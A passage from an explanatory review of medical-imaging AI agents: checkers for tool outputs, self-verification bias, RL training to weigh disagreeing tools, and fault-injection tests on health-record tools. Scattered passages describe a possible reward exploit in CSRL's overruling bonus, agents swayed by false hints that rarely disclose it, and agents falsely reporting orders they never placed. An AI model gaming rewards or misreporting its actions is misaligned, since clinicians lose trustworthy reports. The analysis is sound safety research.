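Most of the lost answers must have been about eyes without glaucoma. The model had 407 points without cards, so it could gain at most 233 more. Each glaucoma photograph among the 178 lost answers adds three points to the loss, and with more than 20 of them, no possible gain could offset the loss. At least 158 of the lost answers were therefore false alarms.

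The published totals don't fix the exact split. The one below is invented, but it matches them.

| | No cards | All cards |
|---|---|---|
| Right on eyes with glaucoma, of 80 | 25 (31%) | 68 (85%) |
| Right on eyes without glaucoma, of 320 | 307 (96%) | 129 (40%) |
| Right overall, of 400 | 332 (83%) | 197 (49%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.636 | 0.627 |

In this version, the model alone misses most glaucoma. With all the cards, it finds most glaucoma but also wrongly flags most eyes without it. Evidence hijacking is a fair description of the 178 cases, but it leaves out the glaucoma that the model found only with the cards.

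How much the exchange matters depends on how common the disease is. In AIROGS, a screening collection that Fang and colleagues list, 3.2% of the photographs show glaucoma. At that rate, the invented split applied to 1,000 eyes would find 10 cases and raise 39 false alarms without cards, and find 27 cases and raise 578 false alarms with all of them. Each condition's balanced accuracy would be the same as before, but few screening services could follow up 578 false alarms.

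On the same point scale, the checker's balanced accuracy of 0.730 is 467 points, 60 more than without cards. Ordinary accuracy stayed within seven percentage points of the no-card result, so the number of correct answers changed by at most about 28. To gain 60 points, the model must have correctly classified roughly 10 to 30 more of the 80 glaucoma photographs. The checker therefore appears to have kept part of the cards' benefit in finding glaucoma while preventing most of the false alarms.

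### Tools that are usually right

The second test was to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. Three programs supplied findings or reports, and a fourth retrieved similar cases. Showing the cards from all four raised balanced accuracy from 0.676 to 0.821, making them much more useful than the glaucoma outlines.

The checker added only 0.016 to this. Its choice of which cards to remove raised the score by 0.034 compared with random removal, but having fewer cards lowered it by 0.018. Zhang and colleagues report the net gain as statistically significant. It amounts to about seven X-rays if both groups of children gained equally. A single 14-billion-parameter model, Hulu-Med-14B, reached 0.822 without tools, which was not significantly different from the full system. However, Hulu-Med-14B's training data include chest X-rays and may overlap with the test data.

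The cards that the checker rejected lowered balanced accuracy to 0.579, well below the score with no cards. The checker evidently filtered out harmful cards here too, but there were fewer to remove. On written medical questions, where the cards quoted passages from reference works, the checker raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 72.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also built a MedRAX-style agent, in which Qwen3-VL-8B calls the tools, judges the outputs and answers in one continuous context. Its balanced accuracy was 0.754 on chest X-rays and 0.544 on glaucoma, where it did worse than the same model with no tools. This agent followed its own published procedure instead of the eight-answer vote, which may explain part of the gap. In a closer comparison, the answering model called the tools itself and used the vote, scoring 0.814 on chest X-rays and 0.606 on glaucoma, still below the version with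 a separate checker.

An agent can check tool outputs and still be fast. The full system took a median of 5.5 seconds per glaucoma photograph, compared with 39.6 to 120.4 seconds for three systems in which several models discuss the outputs.

### A model asked to check its own answer

A model used as both checker and answerer may miss the same things in both roles. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six freely available models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, check their own answers to questions about medical images from five public collections.

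Each model answered a question about an image. The researchers then gave it the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of their verdicts were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, the models accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

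A model that accepts its own wrong answers may be lenient towards all wrong answers, or it may favour its own. To tell which, Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Across 122,364 judgements, every model was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. The odds ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B was 3.17, so if it accepted 50% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 76% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

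Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier attempt, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a separate scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct. Marking the relevant part of the image made the models accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

Repeated checking could lower accuracy. Jin and colleagues passed each verdict back to the model and let it revise its answer over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the revisions made more right answers wrong than they corrected. In each of the five collections, the models corrected at most 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start.

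The models did better with a narrower question. Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, has the model answer again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, such as "left lung" and "right lung", the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model answers this question from the image without seeing either original answer. Another copy then decides which original answer the observation supports, without knowing which came first.

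MirageCheck lowered the average acceptance rate for wrong answers from 71.0% to 39.5%. Using about nine model calls per question, it raised balanced accuracy from about 55% to 61.2%, still not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Jin and colleagues also ran a control, much like Zhang and colleagues' random filter, that withdrew the same number of acceptances at random. On one collection, the control lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%, so the improvement didn't come just from accepting fewer answers.

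### Does the same weakness affect the card checker?

Qwen3-VL-8B was much better at separating correct cards from wrong ones than at doing the same for its own answers. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that it accepted about 70% of its correct answers and 56% of its wrong ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' glaucoma test, its acceptance rate was 54 to 68 percentage points higher for correct cards than for wrong ones.

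There are two likely reasons. Other programs had drawn the outlines, so the checker could not be biased towards its own answer. And whether a line follows the edge of the cup is a narrow question about something visible, much like the questions that made checking more selective in MirageCheck. Jin and colleagues' results therefore suggest, without refuting the card method, that it will work less well for some tools than for others. If a report generator writes "consolidation in the right lower lobe", the card has no outline to compare with the film. The checker has to read the film for consolidation, which is close to the question the answering model will face.

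Zhang and colleagues measured whether each card was right or wrong only in the glaucoma test, so the checker's error rate can't be calculated from the chest X-ray results. Even in the glaucoma test, using the same model to check and to answer is a weakness. If Qwen3-VL-8B can't make out a faint cup edge, it may accept a wrong outline as the checker and then have no way to detect the mistake as the answering model. A checker built on a different model might fail on different photographs, but both models would still depend on the same image.

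### An untested change of camera

All 400 glaucoma photographs came from one hospital and one make of camera, Kowa. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the checker on photographs from another hospital or make of camera. Its admission rates are based on the mistakes that three segmenters made on these photographs, some of which may have been obvious at a glance. The segmenters might make subtler mistakes on photographs from a new camera.

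A first test could use another 400 photographs from the same collection, taken at the same hospital with a Topcon camera and again including 80 glaucoma cases. Because the class mix is identical, a drop in balanced accuracy would be easier to attribute to the camera. The collection's Zeiss and Canon photographs are less suitable because only 10% of them show glaucoma, as *REFUGE Challenge* (2019) reports. The Topcon test would not cover another hospital's patients or diagnostic habits. Fang and colleagues also mention that both eyes of one patient may appear, so the 400 photographs may come from considerably fewer than 400 people.

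A new camera could make the segmenters fail more often and make the checker worse at catching those failures. Suppose 30% of cards are wrong at the original hospital, and the checker admits 80% of correct cards and 20% of wrong ones. It then admits 62% of all cards, and about 10% of those are wrong. If a new camera raises the share of wrong cards to 60% and the checker's rates stay the same, 27% of the admitted cards are wrong. If the checker also starts to admit 40% of wrong cards, that share rises to 43%.

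A hospital that tracked the share of cards admitted might notice the change, because the share would fall from 62% to 44% if the checker still worked as before. If the checker had also deteriorated, which would be more dangerous, the share would fall only to 56% and the change would be harder to notice.

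## Training agents to weigh tools that disagree

Zhang and colleagues' checker is a ready-made model with no training for the job. Another approach is to train the agent on patients with known diagnoses, so that it learns which tool to rely on when tools disagree. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-rays with a method called collaborative synergy reinforcement learning (CSRL). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

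Their agent is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which receives both the film and the tool outputs. It can call six programs: CheXzero, MedKLIP, CheXagent and three versions of the DenseNet classifier, each trained on a different collection of films. Each program returns a score for one disease, such as fluid around the lung, and the agent then gives its own probability for that disease.

### The best tool and the ideal chooser

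If tools fail on different patients, an agent that picked the right tool each time could beat all of them. Gan and colleagues define the possible gain as

Δ = min_k E[ℓ(p_k, y)] − inf_π E[ℓ(π(x, q, p), y)]

Here ℓ measures error, y is the true diagnosis and p_k is the output of tool k. The first term is the average error of the best single tool. The second is the lowest average error any rule π could achieve from the film x, the question q and all the tool outputs p. The gap can't be negative, because one possible rule is to copy the best tool.

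To show that the gap is large, however, they use a different measure, how often at least one tool is right. An ideal chooser that already knows the diagnosis would get this score. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the score rises steadily as they add tools.

The ideal chooser's accuracy would also rise if every tool answered yes or no by flipping a coin. One such tool is right 50% of the time. At least one of two is right 75% of the time, at least one of three 87.5%, and at least one of six 1 − 0.5⁶ = 98.4%. With six tools, the ideal chooser would therefore appear to offer a gain of 48.4 points over the best tool. By the formula, coin flips add nothing, because no rule can use them to work out which coin is right. Similarly, if one program always answers yes and another always answers no, one of the two is right for each patient.

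Researchers faced this problem long before language models. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) describes five simple classifiers, the best of which was right 53.5% of the time and the others about 50%. An ideal chooser, which picks a correct classifier whenever there is one, scored 99.5%, but it would score 96.9% with five independent coin flips. A score of 99.5% may be achievable in practice if each classifier is reliable on a recognisable kind of case, but the score alone can't show whether this is true. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) warns that a selection method may miss the competent classifier even when the pool is guaranteed to contain one.

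A fairer ceiling would ignore the diagnosis when choosing an answer. Six yes-or-no tools can produce 64 patterns of answers. A tester could find the more common diagnosis for each pattern in one group of patients, then use it to predict the diagnoses in another group. If the tools answered at random and equal numbers of patients were sick and healthy, this method would score about 50%. With real tools, any improvement over the best single tool would come from information that an agent could use. The method would miss whatever the agent could learn from the film or the exact scores.

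### What CSRL rewards

Each attempt earns up to three rewards. The first is for an accurate probability and equals 1 − (p̂ − y)², where p̂ is the agent's answer and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The agent earns it only if at least one tool has returned a valid result. The second adds 0.1 if the agent is right when most of the tools it called are wrong, and subtracts 0.1 if it is wrong when most of them are right. The third is 0.1 for using the required format.

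Suppose four tools detect no fluid around the lung and two detect some. In one attempt, the agent overrules the majority and estimates the probability of fluid at 0.70, while in another it follows the majority and estimates 0.20.

| Agent's answer | Patient has fluid | Patient has no fluid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, overruling the majority | 0.91 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.11 | 0.51 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.51 |
| 0.20, following the majority | 0.36 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.46 | 0.96 + 0 + 0.10 = 1.06 |

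The agent attempts each question 16 times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. If the patient has fluid, and 4 attempts answer 0.70 while 12 answer 0.20, the average reward is 0.62. Training makes the reasoning and tool calls in the 4 better attempts more likely, and those in the other 12 less likely.

The squared-error reward encourages the agent to report honest probabilities. If 70% of patients with these scores and similar films have fluid, answering 0.70 earns an average reward of 0.79, while answering 0.90 earns 0.75. The overruling reward preserves this incentive because overruling the majority raises the average reward only when the agent is more likely to be right than wrong.

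However, an agent could exploit the bonus by calling a tool that is likely to be wrong and collecting 0.1 for overruling it, because the majority includes only the tools that the agent called. Gan and colleagues' proof that the reward improves accuracy assumes that the majority's error rate is fixed, but the rate can change if the agent chooses the tools. The bonus is small compared with the main reward, so this exploit may not matter much in practice.

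CSRL also trains more often on disputed cases. For each training film, a program counts how many of the six tools are right. Cases that split the tools three to three come up most often, followed by splits of four to two and five to one. Cases where all six are right or all are wrong come up rarely. The weighting is symmetrical, so a case where two tools are right has the same weight as one where four are. For any given pattern of answers, the training mix therefore keeps the original proportion of sick patients, which prevents the weighting from distorting the agent's probabilities.

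### Results at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals

Gan and colleagues trained the agent on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and tested it on new films from both, then on four outside collections. The comparisons include a majority vote of the tools, with ties counted as no disease, and the single tool that looked best beforehand for each disease. The majority vote is the closest comparison to simple averaging of the tools' probabilities, which they didn't test. The table shows accuracy averaged over diseases.

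| Test set | CheXagent | CheXzero | Majority vote | Best tool per disease | CSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (training source) | 78.6% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 80.1% | 85.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR (training source) | 80.8% | 74.6% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| ChestX-ray14 (outside) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| VinDr-CXR (outside) | 50.2% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 82.2% | 93.5% |
| NIH-Google (outside) | 74.6% | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
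| RSNA (outside) | 49.2% | 68.3% | 74.5% | 49.2% | 77.2% |

CheXzero had the highest average of the six tools, but CSRL beat all six on every test set. Its margin over the best tool on each set was only 0.2 points on MIMIC-CXR but 1.9 to 10.8 points on the outside sets, so its advantage over single tools held on new collections.

CSRL's advantage over voting was smaller. It led by 9.3 and 3.6 points on the training sources and by an average of 3.6 points on the outside sets, but by only 0.1 on VinDr-CXR. On RSNA it led by 2.7 points, but with 1,000 films, chance alone can move either score by almost three points.

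A model can miss disease and still have high accuracy when most patients are healthy, so Gan and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). On VinDr-CXR, CSRL and the vote had the same overall accuracy, but CSRL had a higher F1 (0.482 versus 0.409), so it handled the rarer findings better. Across the four outside sets, F1 averaged 0.524 for CSRL and 0.479 for the vote.

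Three of these four sets, ChestX-ray14, NIH-Google and RSNA, use films from the NIH, so the four sets don't represent four new hospitals. One of the DenseNet tools was also trained on NIH films. That training gave it no obvious advantage, since it was right on only 44.0% of ChestX-ray14 questions, the lowest score of the six. But only VinDr-CXR tests the whole system on films from a source separate from both the agent's training and the NIH collection, and the result against voting on that set is mixed.

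CheXagent's results show how learned trust can fail. It was the most accurate tool on both training sources and the least accurate on VinDr-CXR. On RSNA, a pneumonia collection, the "best tool per disease" rule had the same accuracy and F1 as CheXagent. The rule had evidently picked CheXagent for pneumonia and kept using it when it was no longer the best choice. A logistic regression, which gives each tool a fixed weight, did even worse on RSNA, at 45.9%. Both methods also scored below the simple vote on VinDr-CXR.

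CheXagent's drop might be partly a threshold problem, like Mia's in Grampian, but Gan and colleagues don't report the AUROC, which would help to check this.

CSRL avoided this problem when it could call several tools, but not when Gan and colleagues allowed only one. The one-tool agent's scores were identical to CheXagent's, at 78.6% on CheXpert and 50.7% on ChestX-ray14. It had apparently learned to call CheXagent and repeat its answer. On ChestX-ray14, the agent reached 52.8% with two tools and 69.0% with three, better than the 66.4% of the full six-tool version. Consulting several tools thus seems to have protected the agent more than learning which one to trust.

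The reward for overruling and the emphasis on disputed cases helped less clearly at the new site. On ChestX-ray14, removing the reward left accuracy at 66.4%, and removing the emphasis lowered it by one point. Both features had larger effects on the two training sources. Adding ChestX-ray14 films to the training data lowered accuracy on that collection to 63.8% and left F1 unchanged. Noisy labels may be one reason, because a program had extracted the collection's diagnoses from written reports.

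### Learning from 174 disagreements

CSRL had to weigh six scores, while *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) studies a simpler choice between two tools that answer questions about chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. Its agent, TEA-CXA (tool-expertise-aware chest X-ray agent), is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as CSRL is.

During training, the prompt tells the agent to pick one tool at random when the two disagree, so over repeated attempts at a question it tries trusting each of them. A correct final answer earns 1 point, and following the required formats earns up to 0.2. Nobody labels the questions by type, so the agent has to learn from the rewards which kinds of question each tool answers well.

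The test used 618 multiple-choice questions from CheXbench, a benchmark that combines three collections. Huai and colleagues split the questions into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the parts until they had tested every question. The agent answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu, 66.7% for MedGemma and 69.6% for MedRAX's method with the same language model and tools.

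The published percentages imply that on 174 questions the tools disagreed and exactly one was right. They also allow a comparison with the simplest policy, which is to always trust the same tool.

| Collection | Disagreements with one tool right | Lingshu right | MedGemma right | Trained agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-Restruct | 26 | 16 | 10 | 18 |
| SLAKE | 29 | 23 | 6 | 26 |
| OpenI | 119 | 59 | 60 | 67 |
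| All | 174 | 98 | 76 | 111 |

The agent chose correctly in 63.8% of these disagreements, clearly better than chance, but always trusting Lingshu would have been correct in 56.3%. On SLAKE, Lingshu was much the better tool, so the agent had little left to learn beyond trusting it. OpenI is the harder test because the tools were equally good there, so the agent had to judge which one to trust on each question. It was right on 67 of 119, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten.

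Lingshu, the better of the two tools, was right on 434 questions. At least one tool was right on 510 (82.5%), so choosing perfectly between them would have gained 76. The agent got 456 right, a gain of 22, but only 13 of those came from choosing better between the tools. The other nine must have come from questions that both tools got wrong. Training can also improve a model's own reading. The same language model, trained without any tools, rose from 52.4% to 62.8%.

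In one published case, Lingshu gave a detailed but wrong explanation, and MedGemma gave a short, correct answer. An untrained agent used Lingshu's answer, while the trained agent used MedGemma's. Training an agent on results can evidently counter a preference for answers that merely sound thorough. However, the training and test questions came from the same three collections, so the experiment can't show whether what the agent learned about which tool to rely on would carry over to a new hospital.

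### RadAgent's strategy for chest CT

CSRL and TEA-CXA mostly learn what to do with answers that arrive together. The chest CT agent in *RadAgent* learns a longer strategy for choosing each next step. It runs on Qwen3-14B, a model that reads only text, so everything it learns about a scan comes from tools. There are ten:

- a report generator, which uses the model CT-Chat to draft a first report
- a question-answering tool for the whole scan, also based on CT-Chat
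- a question-answering tool for single slices, based on Gemma 3
- a classifier, CT-CLIP, which scores 18 diseases
- two segmenters, one for organs and one for fluid around the lungs or heart
- three tools that pick out slices
- a tool that adjusts contrast for lung, bone or soft tissue

The agent starts with CT-Chat's draft and works through a checklist that a language model wrote and a radiologist corrected. The checklist covers the airways, the lung tissue, the lining of the lungs, the heart, the large vessels and centre of the chest, the diaphragm and upper abdomen, the bones, the chest wall, and devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

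Most of the training reward depends on how well the findings in the agent's report match those in the radiologist's report. Smaller rewards encourage the agent to use varied tools, use their outputs and, later in training, follow the checklist. Without the checklist reward, the agent stopped following the checklist. One reward counts tool calls that run successfully. It penalises crashes, but a call that runs normally and returns a wrong finding still receives the full reward.

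The team trained and tested the agent on CT-RATE, a collection of scans from one centre. Its F1, averaged over the 18 diseases, was 5.8 points higher than that of CT-Chat alone. This was a relative gain of 35.4%, which implies that the score rose from about 16 to 22 out of 100, a real improvement on a weak starting point. *RadSight* (2026) reports an F1 of 36.5 on CT-RATE for a newer model and finds that CT-Chat's sensitivity is below 16%, although the two papers' tests may differ in detail.

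The team also tested the trained agent on 3,632 outside scans from Duke University's health system in the United States, and it again did significantly better than CT-Chat. Training seems to have made the difference, because an untrained agent with the same tools and checklist had a significantly lower F1 than CT-Chat at Duke when the team pooled all the findings. This is good evidence that the strategy was useful beyond the hospital where the agent learned it. But the tools stayed the same and CT-Chat is one of them, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the whole system lost at Duke.

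The trained agent relied mainly on three of its ten tools: the report generator, the classifier and the whole-scan question-answering tool, which it called repeatedly. The report generator and the question-answering tool both use CT-Chat, so much of the checking consists of asking CT-Chat about a draft it wrote. The agent is instructed to settle conflicts by majority agreement. If a new scanner causes CT-Chat to miss something in the draft, CT-Chat may well miss it again when asked.

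One published run shows how weak such a check can be. The draft mentioned small lung nodules, but the classifier scored nodules at 0.43 and returned a negative result. The final report kept the nodules without mentioning the conflict. It also stated that "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present", which repeats the checklist's examples without identifying which device the patient has. In another run, the whole-scan tool failed visibly when it returned a request for a scan it should already have had. The agent then extracted five slices and used the slice tool to find several catheters.

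### Robustness and faithfulness under hints

The team also tested how easily a suggestion from the user could sway the agent. They took 1,000 CT-RATE scans, picked one disease for each, and ran the agent three times, once without a hint, once with a correct hint and once with a false one. A false hint might read "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" when the scan showed none.

Robustness is the share of initially correct findings that remain correct after a false hint. RadAgent scored 83.7% and CT-Chat 58.9%. RadAgent therefore lost 16.3% of its correct findings and CT-Chat 41.1%, which is the measure used in Roy and colleagues' audit. But the false hints came from the user, while the tools worked as usual and could contradict them, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do if a tool were wrong.

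Faithfulness measures how often a system openly acknowledged a hint, as in "based on your hint", when that hint, true or false, had changed its finding to match. RadAgent scored 37.0% and CT-Chat zero. The comparison favours RadAgent because graders could search its whole trajectory for an acknowledgement, whereas CT-Chat produces only a report. A separate language model did the grading, and a second one agreed with it on 91% of a sample of RadAgent's cases. The team treats 37.0% as an upper limit, so even a radiologist who read the full trajectory would find no acknowledgement of the hint in at least 63% of the cases where it had changed the result.

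### Reusing sequences that worked

*Evolving Medical Imaging Agents via Experience-driven Self-skill Discovery* (Fan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MACRO, an agent that learns which sequences of tools to reuse. When a run ends in a correct diagnosis, MACRO stores the tool calls from that run. Any sequence that recurs often enough becomes a new tool. For glaucoma, one such sequence converts the photograph to greyscale, outlines the cup and disc, and calculates their ratio.

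On REFUGE2, adding these combined tools raised balanced accuracy from 83.9% to 90.6%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.7%. Another agent, MedAgent-Pro, scored 90.4%. On heart ultrasound, MACRO scored 77.2% and MedAgent-Pro scored 77.8%.

MACRO's final stage rewards a run for containing a stored sequence, whether or not the diagnosis is right. Correct diagnoses only determine which sequences are stored. In Wang and colleagues' X-Ragent, by contrast, rewards for good tool use count only when the answer is correct. MACRO's reward could become harmful after a change of camera, because the agent would have learned to prefer a familiar sequence even if the segmenter in that sequence no longer worked well. Fan and colleagues present MACRO as a remedy for differences between hospitals, but they didn't move a trained agent from one hospital to another in any of their three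 tests.

### When learned trust goes out of date

All four methods store past experience of particular tools, and an update or a new scanner can make that experience misleading. Suppose two tools disagree on 200 of every 1,000 patients. At the training hospital, tool A is right in 140 of these cases and tool B in 60, so the agent learns to trust A. If a new scanner then reduces A's accuracy more than B's, so that A is right in only 80 cases and B in 120, the agent will be wrong in 120 cases, compared with an average of 100 if it chose by coin flip. The tools' names, descriptions and output formats haven't changed, so the agent has no obvious reason to reconsider.

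*RadAgent* acknowledges that its agent is optimised for the tools it was trained with and may perform less well as they change. Gan and colleagues list changing sets of tools as future work. Huai and colleagues train an agent on the dataset where it will be used because tools perform differently on different datasets. For the same reason, a hospital can't assume that an agent trained at another hospital will suit it.

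Experiments outside medicine are somewhat encouraging, though they tested problems that are easier to detect than silent failures. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) renamed tools and their inputs after training. Agents trained by reinforcement learning kept their accuracy more steadily than agents trained to copy examples, which came to depend on the exact names. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a small model on tasks with deliberately altered tool descriptions and inputs. This closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by tools failing during a run, which the training had not included. For imaging agents, a closer equivalent to silent failures would be to make different tools less accurate at random during training, so that no tool was always reliable.

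*RadAgent* proposes retraining, which takes a lot of computation. CSRL was trained for about 75 rounds of 256 questions with 16 attempts at each, or roughly 307,000 runs. RadAgent's training took 7,200 runs, but each involved a whole CT scan and several large models. Both also need a trusted diagnosis or report for every training case, and these are scarce after a scanner change, as they were in Grampian. Using a tenth of the training data lowered CSRL's accuracy on three test sets from 77.8% to 74.9%, so a smaller retraining set might recover much of the benefit. But the tools stayed the same in that experiment, so the agent did not have to unlearn anything.

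## Deliberate faults in patient records and tool calls

An agent can learn which tools to trust and still go wrong because a request times out or a search returns another patient's record. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cause such faults on purpose in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, a preprint that tests agents on electronic health records, not images. The MedToolFault benchmark injects errors into the tool calls, and MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, tries to recover from the faults.

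The results matter for imaging because imaging agents also handle records. They may fetch a patient's earlier scans and reports or file a result. In *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026), agents compare earlier and later CT scans and submit breast MRI reports, using a radiology viewer connected to an image server. Zhan and colleagues' agents use FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records that also has formats for imaging studies and finished radiology reports (*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, 2026). The images themselves usually use a separate standard, DICOM, which MedToolFault doesn't cover.

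### The tasks and the six faults

The tasks come from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark for which two doctors wrote 300 tasks about 100 de-identified patients, such as finding the latest magnesium level or ordering a new blood sugar test if the last one is more than a year old. The benchmark's program checked the content of each order but never sent it to the server, so it couldn't distinguish a completed order from a failed one or detect a duplicate left by a second attempt. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) concludes that a benchmark for clinical actions must return the same responses as the record system would. Zhan and colleagues do carry out the orders and then inspect the patient's record.

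The study tests each agent on 255 of the tasks, 60 of which require a change to the record, and then repeats the tasks with 806 assigned faults. The imaging examples in this table are invented and were not tested in the study.

| Fault | What happens in MedToolFault | Runs | Illustration from imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects the search field "patient" and now expects "subject" | 152 | After an archive upgrade, a search for earlier CT scans fails because a field has a new name |
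| Temporary outage | The server returns an error | 255 | The archive is briefly unavailable when the agent requests last year's film |
| Stale or incomplete data | A search returns an outdated result | 71 | The archive returns the 2023 scan but not the 2025 one, so the agent measures a nodule's growth from the wrong date |
| Wrong patient | A search returns another patient's results | 104 | The earlier film belongs to someone with the same name |
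| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | 104 | A trainee's first report mentions a fracture that the signed report rules out |
| Write with unknown outcome | The reply times out, in half the runs after the server has saved the order | 120 | The connection drops while the agent is filing a report |

An outage or a changed interface produces an error message, which alerts the agent to the fault. Stale data and another patient's results arrive in the usual format, so they go unnoticed unless someone checks the date or the patient identifier.

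### What counts as success

A run is a safe success if the agent gives the right answer, makes every required change to the record and makes no forbidden change. Forbidden changes include duplicate orders, orders with the wrong content and orders for the wrong patient. Zhan and colleagues call a record with a forbidden change an unsafe state.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the agent must order 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 by which the patient's level is below a threshold. If the threshold is 3.5 and the patient's level is 3.2, the correct order is 30 units.

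| What the agent does | Safe success | Unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| Orders 30 units once and reports this correctly | Yes | No |
| Orders 30 units twice | No | Yes |
| Orders 30 units for another patient | No | Yes |
| Orders nothing but reports that it placed the order | No | No |

Because of the last row, a low count of unsafe states can be misleading. An agent that never placed an order would cause no unsafe states, but a patient who needed potassium could be harmed. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat unsafe states as rule violations, not as a measure of injury.

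### A timeout after the order went through

When the agent looks up a test result, MedGuard fetches the authoritative record and any further pages of results. It checks that the patient and the test match the request, and keeps only results the laboratory has finalised or corrected. If a search field has been renamed, it finds the new name in the server's published description. It retries failed lookups a limited number of times.

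An agent can safely repeat a lookup, but repeating an order may create a duplicate. Before sending an order, MedGuard searches the record for equivalent orders and saves their identifiers. Suppose a patient has order number 17, for 30 units, from last week. The agent places an equivalent order, the server saves it as number 18, and the reply times out. MedGuard searches again and finds 17 and 18. Because exactly one is new, it treats the order as complete and doesn't send it again.

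If the server had not saved the order, the second search would have found only number 17, and MedGuard would have sent the order again. Without the first search, MedGuard could mistake last week's order for the new one, and the patient would get no potassium today. If the second search fails or finds several new orders, MedGuard treats the outcome as unknown.

An agent that repeated the request would have created order 19 and doubled the dose. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, automatic retries produced duplicates in 51 of the 60 runs in which the server had already saved the order. The unprotected agent produced five, and MedGuard produced none. With MedGuard, no model tested created duplicates in these runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini created none without it either, but they failed most of their tasks, so the absence of duplicates is weak evidence that an agent places the right orders.

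### More successes, and sometimes more harm

Zhan and colleagues ran eight freely available models with at most 14 billion parameters each, and tested one of them both with and without its reasoning mode. On tasks that a model could solve when no faults were introduced, the unprotected agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults. MedGuard raised the rate of safe success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

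The testers assigned a fault to each of these runs, so the failure rates don't predict how often an agent would fail in a hospital. If faults affected one task in 100 and an agent failed half of those, faults would make it fail one task in 200.

The next table covers all tasks, including those a model couldn't solve. The figures for unsafe states are out of the 202 fault runs that required a change to the record.

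| Model | Safe success, no faults, unprotected | Safe success, faults, unprotected | Safe success, faults, MedGuard | Unsafe states, unprotected | Unsafe states, MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |

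With MedGuard, unsafe states rose for Llama, for Phi, for Qwen2.5-14B, and for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Qwen3-8B in that mode also had the largest gain in safe success. Unsafe states and safe successes can both rise because a run in which the agent omits a necessary order counts as neither.

Llama did particularly badly, with 174 unsafe runs out of 202. An unsafe run can't count as a safe success, so Llama handled at most 28 of the required changes properly. This is probably because MedGuard gets a weak model past failed lookups, which gives it more chances to write something wrong. MedGuard checks whether an order arrived, but it can't check whether the order was the right one.

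Ministral had the same problem on another set of tasks, in which Zhan and colleagues varied the test results and thresholds that determine what the agent should do. MedGuard raised Ministral's safe success by 22.9 points, but the gain came from runs that required no change. Among the 504 runs that required one, the number with unsafe states rose from 172 to 307.

Qwen3.5 had the opposite problem on tasks built from another collection of records. With MedGuard, its unsafe states fell from 12 to zero in 435 runs, but its successes also fell, from 481 to 297 of 732 under faults and from 125 to 69 of 138 without them. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. Without those details, the agent could not correct its request, so it repeated the invalid one and never placed the order. On the same tasks, GPT-OSS-20B went from 519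 successes to 726 and from 62 unsafe states to none. A safeguard therefore needs to be tested with the model it will protect.

### Where the gains came from

In Roy and colleagues' audit, telling agents to verify a tool's findings helped only partly. Zhan and colleagues similarly gave agents a checklist for patient identity, evidence and the outcome of writes. These agents could use the same lookups as MedGuard.

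| Model | Unprotected | Checklist | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

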